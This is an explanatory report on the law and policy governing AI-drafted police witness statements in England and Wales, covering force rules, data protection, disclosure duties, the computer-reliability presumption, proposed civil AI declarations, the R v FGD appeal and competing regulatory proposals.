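Every chief constable in England and Wales signed a covenant on AI in 2023. In the NPCC's *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024), Murray linked it to a commitment that police use of AI would always be "responsible, transparent and explainable". A chief constable who breaks this public promise can expect criticism, but a defendant could not have a statement excluded from a trial for that reason alone.

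The College of Policing's Authorised Professional Practice, which includes guidance on data-driven technologies, carries more weight. The College expects officers to follow it unless they have a good reason not to. The College's August notice barring Copilot from evidential work without approval is more specific, but it only summarises a training course.

Force policy binds officers more directly, because their professional standards require them to follow it and they can face discipline if they don't. Under the Surrey and Sussex policy, staff must work through a decision flowchart before they use any language model, and should normally choose Microsoft's tools over alternatives. They must not use a model to create documents that may enter the criminal justice system until they have consulted the managers responsible for that area of work, the legal team and the information management team.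 They must also fully understand the risks and get sign-off from whoever is responsible for those risks. The forces' stated reason is that these models can give plausible but wrong answers.

A court statement is such a document, so an officer in Surrey who drafted one in Copilot without approval would have broken the policy months before Murray's intervention became public. With approval, the officer would have complied, but the policy sets no error rate for the approver to apply. Derbyshire had stricter rules on data, yet a senior detective there is accused of breaking them, and neither approach is much use unless the force can see what its officers type.

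The Surrey and Sussex policy could make that harder because it requires users to disable chat history where they can, so that the information they enter does not become training data. This protects victims' privacy, but the chat history may be the only copy of an officer's request and the model's replies. If the forces approved Copilot for a statement, the officer would need to save the exchange somewhere else.

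The two forces also promise to keep a register of their AI systems and of how they assessed those systems for bias, partly to answer freedom of information requests. A defence lawyer could learn from the register that the forces have Copilot, but not necessarily whether an officer had used it in a particular client's case.

### What data protection law adds

Data protection law binds every force, and a regulator can investigate and fine forces that break it. Surrey Police and Sussex Police require staff to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned, before an AI project uses personal data. They also tell staff to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary.

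That test could be an obstacle to AI drafting. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats information about someone's health or sex life as sensitive, and an interview with a victim of rape or domestic abuse will often contain both. Police need to take the victim's statement, but they may not need AI to write it, since an officer can do so by hand. A force might answer that the test applies to the purpose of the work and not to each piece of software, or that a particular officer needs the help, for example because of dyslexia.

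The Act also requires police to keep personal data accurate. When ADA generated a sentence saying that a man had a known history of violence, which was not in the interview, it created false personal data about him. If the sentence had stayed in a real case file, he could have complained to the regulator as well as challenging the evidence in court, but he would first have had to find out that the sentence came from the software.

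The Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* also names the Equality Act 2010 among the laws that apply. A force could breach its equality duties by using a tool that made many more mistakes with one group of witnesses, such as people with a speech impairment. Neither Act requires police to explain on a statement how they wrote it.

### Do police have to say that AI drafted a statement?

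No published rule appears to require police to tell the CPS or the defence explicitly that AI drafted a statement. The Criminal Procedure Rules do not require a statement to identify who or what drafted it. The Surrey and Sussex policy requires internal approval but does not mention telling prosecutors. The CPS and the NPCC have been developing a joint procedure for introducing AI into criminal justice, which would be an obvious place for such a duty.

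The general disclosure rules only partly cover AI-drafted statements. If an officer corrects an AI draft before the witness signs it, police should keep the uncorrected draft and list it as unused material. But in the most worrying case, when the witness signs exactly what the software wrote, there is no differing draft to keep. Police should still list the recording and any transcript, though neither would necessarily reveal that AI had turned the interview into a statement.

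Another gap is that the prosecution's statutory duty to disclose unused material begins only when a defendant pleads not guilty in a magistrates' court or the case goes to the Crown Court. Most defendants in magistrates' courts plead guilty, so many will never see a schedule that mentions an AI draft. Prosecutors have a narrower duty to hand over some material earlier if fairness requires it, but they can't do so if police haven't told them the material exists.

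Software may also soon help to write the schedules. Officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that the CPS then decided to take no further, according to *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The Home Office wants to reduce that burden. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, interprets the July reforms as the first official approval for prosecutors to use software to identify relevant and disclosable material without human review. If a tool overlooked an officer's exchange with Copilot, the defence might never learn of it. The Home Office intends to address such concerns through the planned national forum on disclosure technology.

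An explicit disclosure rule would not be hard to write. The 2014 national process already required a statement to disclose if an officer had typed it in the witness's absence, and Hertfordshire's statements included a declaration that officers had used AI. If every AI-drafted MG11 carried a similar line, the prosecutor and the defence would see it when they received the statement, even if the defendant later pleaded guilty.

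### The presumption that computers work properly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 after complaints that it was an unnecessary burden for routine records. Since then, a defendant who doubts a record has usually had to point to a fault, often in a system that only the other side can inspect.

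The Post Office convictions discredited this arrangement. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it was not. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about the faults was partly to blame, but the presumption also helped to put the burden on people who could not prove that the software was wrong.

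From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence generated by software. It is unclear what the ministry has decided since.

Reforming the presumption that computers work correctly would probably do little about AI-drafted statements. In the Horizon cases, prosecutors asked courts to trust figures that a computer had produced. With a witness statement, they ask the court to trust the witness, who has signed the text and declared it true. The court doesn't need to presume anything about the drafting software, so abolishing the presumption would not give the defence a new way to challenge the statement.

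The idea of a computer "working properly" also fits a language model badly. Horizon's shortfalls came from faults that engineers could in principle find and fix. A model that adds a clear view of the suspect to a statement, when the witness never described one, may be running exactly as designed, because it generates likely text whether or not the text is true. Proof that the software had not malfunctioned would therefore be very weak evidence that the witness had said those words.

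The presumption could still matter if the prosecution relied directly on an automatic transcript, or on a tool's log to prove which words the officer had added, because the court would then be relying on the computer's own record. A stricter rule might require the prosecution to show that the record was reliable. That would help defendants who already knew that police had used AI, but it would not help others find out.

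### The declaration proposed for civil courts

Civil courts may soon ask witnesses directly about AI. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises ministers and judges on civil procedure, published its final report on AI in court documents. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction, which is a set of instructions that supplements the court rules. The proposals are not yet in force because the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction.

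Under the recommendation, a witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. The Council's working group wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It was concerned with how AI affected the evidence, not with whether someone had used a particular tool. An expert witness could use AI in ways that influenced a report, but would have to declare this in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence.

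The Civil Justice Council's working group had started from a similar idea. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), it sought to let courts benefit from AI without losing public confidence in the rule of law. Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* explains that the interim proposals concentrated on AI that generates evidence and treated administrative uses differently. For trial witness statements, the proposed ban on generating content covered altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing what the witness had said, according to *A I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement*, by the law firm Reed Smith.

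A statement drafted by ADA would fail that test even if it contained no hallucinations. ADA selected, ordered and rephrased the content, so a witness could not truthfully declare that AI had not influenced it. If criminal courts copied the proposed civil rule, it would in effect ban drafting tools, not just require labelling. A tool that only transcribed the interview would be more likely to pass, provided an officer wrote the statement from the transcript.

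| What the witness would declare | Status in December 2026 | Could a witness declare this about an ADA draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true to the best of their knowledge and belief | Required in criminal cases | Yes, if they believe the contents |
| AI did not generate or influence the substantive content | Recommended for civil cases | No |
| AI helped to write the statement, and how | Not required of witnesses of fact | Yes |

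The third type of declaration has a precedent in Parliament. Dolan and Hill report that House of Lords committees now require people to state whether they used AI to help with written evidence. Dolan and Hill suggest amending the statement of truth so that witnesses declare either that AI did not produce their statement or that AI assisted them. For police, a declaration of assistance would suit existing practice better than a denial, since witnesses already sign statements that an officer has written. It would also give the defence a reason to ask for the recording and the drafts.

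Some in the consultation did not think civil courts needed a new declaration. In June, the working group acknowledged that many worries about AI overlap with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reported that the group was still considering whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination were enough. Lawyers have also long been able to influence a witness's wording.

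By October, the group had decided in favour of the declaration. The case for an extra safeguard is even stronger in criminal courts. Witnesses often miss changes to their own accounts, so their signatures are weak protection. Nobody cross-examines a witness whose statement is read out in court under section 9. When witnesses are cross-examined, barristers can question them more effectively if they know that software may have chosen the words.

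A more practical objection is that the meaning of "influenced" is unclear. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* warned that even routine preparation and research might count. Suppose an officer asks an AI assistant which facts prove burglary, then uses the answer to question a witness. The AI has arguably influenced the statement even though the officer wrote every word. The working group's focus on results helps with spell-checkers and formatting, but it doesn't settle this case. A criminal rule could avoid much of the difficulty by having the officer list the stages at which AI was used, from the interview to the final draft.

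### What criminal courts have said

Criminal courts have no equivalent declaration, but the Court of Appeal has considered how a trial should deal with evidence that AI may have influenced. In *R v FGD* (2026), the complainant in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. Documents on the complainant's phone contained a summary of the alleged events and 24 likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge decided that this was coaching, which the law forbids, and halted the case because a fair trial had become impossible.

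The appeal judges reversed that decision on 4 June, two days before Murray's intervention became public. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded some years before the trial and long before the complainant used AI. The jury could also see everything the AI had suggested, whereas coaching by a person usually happens in private and leaves no full record. The judges thought the trial process could deal with any unfairness, for example by showing the jury the documents and giving a firm warning about them.

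*FGD* did not involve police drafting, but its reasoning gives forces a strong reason to keep records. Keeping the original interview and every exchange with the tool lets a jury compare what the witness said with what the software wrote. If police delete either, the prosecution loses the features that saved the case in *FGD*. The judges warned that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding evidence because a witness used AI.

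The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, one of the bodies the judges asked to consider regulating AI in criminal cases, met eight days later. One of the three appeal judges, Mr Justice Griffiths, attended as a member, as did Paul Jarvis KC, who had argued the appeal for the prosecution. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), record no discussion of AI. The committee was due to meet again in July and October and may have discussed AI then, but in mid-November Dolan and Hill were still proposing a change to the statement of truth.

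When the committee discussed expert witnesses that day, members agreed that procedural rules can't decide whether expert evidence is admissible. But they thought it would help if experts had to state in their reports whether any regulator oversees them. A similar rule on AI could require police to declare that they had used a drafting tool, while still leaving the judge to decide what to do about the statement.

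### A standards body or a new law?

The law reform charity JUSTICE wants an independent body to set standards that every force must meet. Its *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025) warned that experiments by 43 forces without common technical standards could cause miscarriages of justice. Its examples include an AI tool that drafted a statement from body-worn camera audio and invented a police officer who was not at the scene. It also reported that some American prosecutors refuse to work with AI-drafted statements because of errors like this.

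The new body would put its standards into statutory codes of practice, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic work. A court can take a breach of the forensic code into account when it decides a question in a case. If a similar code covered AI drafting, a defence lawyer could show that the force had skipped a required test or failed to save the prompts, and ask the judge to consider that when deciding whether to admit the statement. The lawyer cannot make that argument under the 2023 covenant.

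Murray backed JUSTICE's call for a central body when he was the NPCC's lead on AI, and said that policing needed "considered standards, legal clarity, and robust governance". Six months later he was running PoliceAI, which meets part of JUSTICE's demand because it can help forces test and buy tools. But its standards are not mandatory, and it has little independence because it is part of policing.

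Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, is more worried about delay. In a speech in June 2026, he argued that forces should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. Anna Cardoso of the civil liberties group Liberty, who responded to the speech on 1 July, quotes him in *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) as saying that criminals "are not constrained by governance, or procurement rules". A force that waits several years for Parliament may indeed leave officers with slow methods while offenders use better ones.

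Cardoso agreed that a new law for each tool would be impractical. Liberty instead wants one overarching law that can adapt as technology changes, rules on what police may buy, and a regulator with the power to hold forces to account. That answers most of Rowley's objection, because a regulator could update a code much faster than Parliament could pass an Act. Forces would still have to wait for a tool to pass, but Murray had already asked for such a wait for statement drafting.

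Rowley's comparison with criminals is also less persuasive for court statements than for, say, tracing online fraud. Offenders' use of AI gives police a reason to analyse evidence faster, but it does not make an inaccurate witness statement more acceptable to a court.

Cardoso opposes voluntary rules partly because, she says, chief constables have yet to honour the covenant. She also cites the West Midlands error and the still unproven allegations against the Derbyshire detective. The stronger evidence is that several forces began using commercial drafting tools before anyone had finished assessing them, even though every chief constable had signed the covenant.

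Liberty and JUSTICE disagree about who should regulate police use of AI. Cardoso wants the government to give PoliceAI the power to regulate police and AI, and to make funding for a tool conditional on the force first showing that the tool is effective, safe and compatible with human rights. This would be quicker than creating another organisation, and ministers could attach conditions to grants without a new Act. But PoliceAI would then be regulating products that compete with its own. The independent body JUSTICE proposes would avoid that conflict of interest but would take more time and money.

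### The Home Office's position

The Home Office prefers to leave the decision with chief officers. Its factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, states that police use of AI must be lawful, ethical and transparent, and should follow a robust assessment. Chief officers are to weigh accuracy, cost, training, data quality, ethics and public acceptance. They know their force's needs and already answer for its work under laws that Parliament has passed.

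The weakness in this position became clear in June, when Murray had to step in because some forces had skipped the assessments they were supposed to make before using AI tools. The Home Office can reply that the system worked, since a national lead noticed the problem and no chief constable is known to have refused his advice. That reply depends on PoliceAI finding out which tools forces are using, which the planned public register should make easier.

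The Starmer government was open to legislating on police technology. In December 2025 it consulted on a legal framework for facial recognition and similar tools, and in July 2026 it promised a law to allow the use of AI to review evidence. Neither plan covers statement drafting. That government has since left office, and its successor may take a different view.

### Police budgets and local scrutiny

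In September 2026, *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the "global threat" from AI* (Bisknell, 2026) reported that the county's police and crime commissioner considered AI a global threat but believed the cash-strapped force had no choice but to use it to meet demand. At the time, a Derbyshire officer was under criminal investigation over AI-generated evidence.

The argument is reasonable for tools that clearly save time. An officer who spends days redacting video could be answering calls instead. The argument is much weaker for drafting statements, because Hertfordshire's officers took longer with ADA and the only randomised trial of a comparable product found no significant saving. A force short of money has particular reason to avoid a tool that creates extra checking and disclosure work. Thorne accepts that checking AI output takes some of the time saved, but thinks this may be necessary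 in criminal justice, because someone must be able to account for where the evidence came from and why a court should trust it.

Some areas are setting up local oversight without waiting for national rules. In August, Darryl Preston, the police and crime commissioner for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, announced a panel to give independent advice on the ethical use of AI by the county's police (Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner, *Do you want to influence how AI is used*, 2026). By November, the case for the panel had come to include concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust (Elworthy, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, 2026). The panel is advisory, so the chief constable would still make the final decision.

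Advice can be useful if a force brings the right questions to a panel early enough. Essex's ethics committee advised on Draft One while the tool was still on trial. Cardoso describes how Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council built risk-scoring models from a database covering more than 90% of Bristol's population. The force said it had a dedicated ethics group to review its AI, but records from 2023 showed that the group had never met, because the force had not identified any model that raised ethical issues. Two of the models were later withdrawn as inaccurate or unfit for operational use.

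A local panel is therefore more likely to catch an unsuitable drafting tool if it can choose which tools to examine rather than wait for the force to refer them. It also needs access to test results and example drafts, which a supplier may regard as confidential. Even then, a local panel can't protect defendants in other force areas, and 43 panels could reach different conclusions about the same product. The government also plans to abolish police and crime commissioners, so Cambridgeshire's panel may soon need another body to appoint its members and publish its advice.
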